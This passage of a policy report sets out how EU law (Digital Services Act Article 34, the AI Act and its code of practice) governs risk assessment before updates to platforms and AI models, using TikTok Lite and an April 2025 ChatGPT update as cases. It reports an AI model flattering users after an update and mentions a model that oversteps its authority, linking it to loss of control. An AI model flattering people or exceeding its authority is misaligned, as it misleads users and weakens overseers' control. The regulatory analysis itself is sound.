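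Public release notes help outsiders connect a change in behaviour with an update. OpenAI gave little information about the April update beyond Altman's short announcement, and later explained that it had expected the change to be fairly subtle. Detailed notes take work, and they may help competitors or people who want to misuse the model. A company also can't list a fault it doesn't know about, so an honest note on 25 April might have listed better memory and fresher data without mentioning flattery. Even so, a business using the model could have read the note and rerun its own tests that day, instead of trying to work out a week later why its software had started flattering people.

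### The duty to assess risk before launch

Companies can drop any of these practices when a deadline approaches, but in the EU part of the review is a legal duty. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services, including harm to fundamental rights, at least once a year and before deploying functions "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

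The Commission enforced this duty in 2024 against TikTok Lite, a new version of the TikTok app that launched in France and Spain that April. Its rewards programme gave users points for engagement such as watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*. The Commission worried that the programme could be addictive, especially for children.

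On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to provide its risk assessment. TikTok didn't, and on 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the TikTok Lite Rewards programme. Two days later TikTok suspended it voluntarily. The European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) reports that on 5 August, 105 days after opening proceedings, the Commission made TikTok's promise of permanent withdrawal binding. TikTok also promised not to launch another programme that would get round the withdrawal.

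This was much faster than most of the corrections in the table, and the missing assessment was enough to open the case without proof that anyone had become addicted. But the Commission acted only after the launch, and because the case ended in commitments, it did little to clarify how large a change must be before Article 34 applies. A scheme that pays users to watch videos is an easy example. The MSI launch probably would have counted too, but raising a reply weight from 5 to 6 presumably wouldn't.

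An assessment can also be poor. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Advancing Platform Accountability* concluded that the first published round of assessments, from 19 platforms and search engines, fell far short of what the law made possible.

ChatGPT came under the same article on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, against a threshold of 45 million. The Commission gave OpenAI four months to comply, until January 2027. According to Search Engine Journal, the designation isn't a finding of wrongdoing, but breaches can lead to fines of up to 6% of global annual revenue. OpenAI must assess risks that include effects on users' mental well-being, so the assessment could cover sycophancy.

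It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that they apply to the search function, and that many questions will be answered only as the Commission supervises the service. A user who asks for marriage advice may never trigger a web search, so the duties may not cover that conversation. The duty to assess a change in advance also depends on what the company foresees. OpenAI thought the April 2025 update was subtle, so it might well have concluded that no assessment was necessary.

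### EU rules for updating general-purpose models

The AI Act applies to the model itself, whether or not it searches the web. It has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run and count any later development by the same company as part of the same model. The company must keep its documentation up to date and assess systemic risks continuously, with more thorough checks before key decisions. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

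Under the code of practice by Samwald and colleagues, an update matters if it materially changes what the model can do or tends to do, for example through further training. If a deliberate change undermines the company's earlier case that the risks are acceptable, the company must complete a full new assessment and update its report to the AI Office before releasing the change. A new system prompt could presumably trigger this requirement too, if its effect were large enough.

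The code would fit GPT-6.1 Astra better than GPT-4o. It lists four risks that every company must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A model that oversteps its authority is clearly relevant to loss of control. Flattery is harder to place, because the code describes manipulation as strategic and aimed at large populations or powerful people. Public mental health appears only in a longer list that companies should draw on when they look for other risks.

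Companies can also skip some steps, including outside evaluation, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed. To qualify, it must score at most slightly higher on relevant quick benchmarks and have no known difference that could be expected to increase the risk materially. Like a guardrail metric, this rule works well for faults that a company measures but poorly for others. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI couldn't have known how much more sycophantic the new version was.

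Some duties begin only after harm has occurred. A company that follows the code must report a death involving its model to the AI Office within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15 days. A regulator could then learn much sooner about evidence like the worrying emails OpenAI received, if the company recognises that its model was involved.

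The public will see less than the AI Office, which receives the full reports. Samwald and colleagues ask companies to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and allow companies to remove sensitive commercial information.

These rules mostly don't apply to businesses that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such businesses take on a provider's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most fine-tuning takes far less, so a shop that trains a model to be more agreeable to its customers would normally have no duty under these rules to assess the result before launch.
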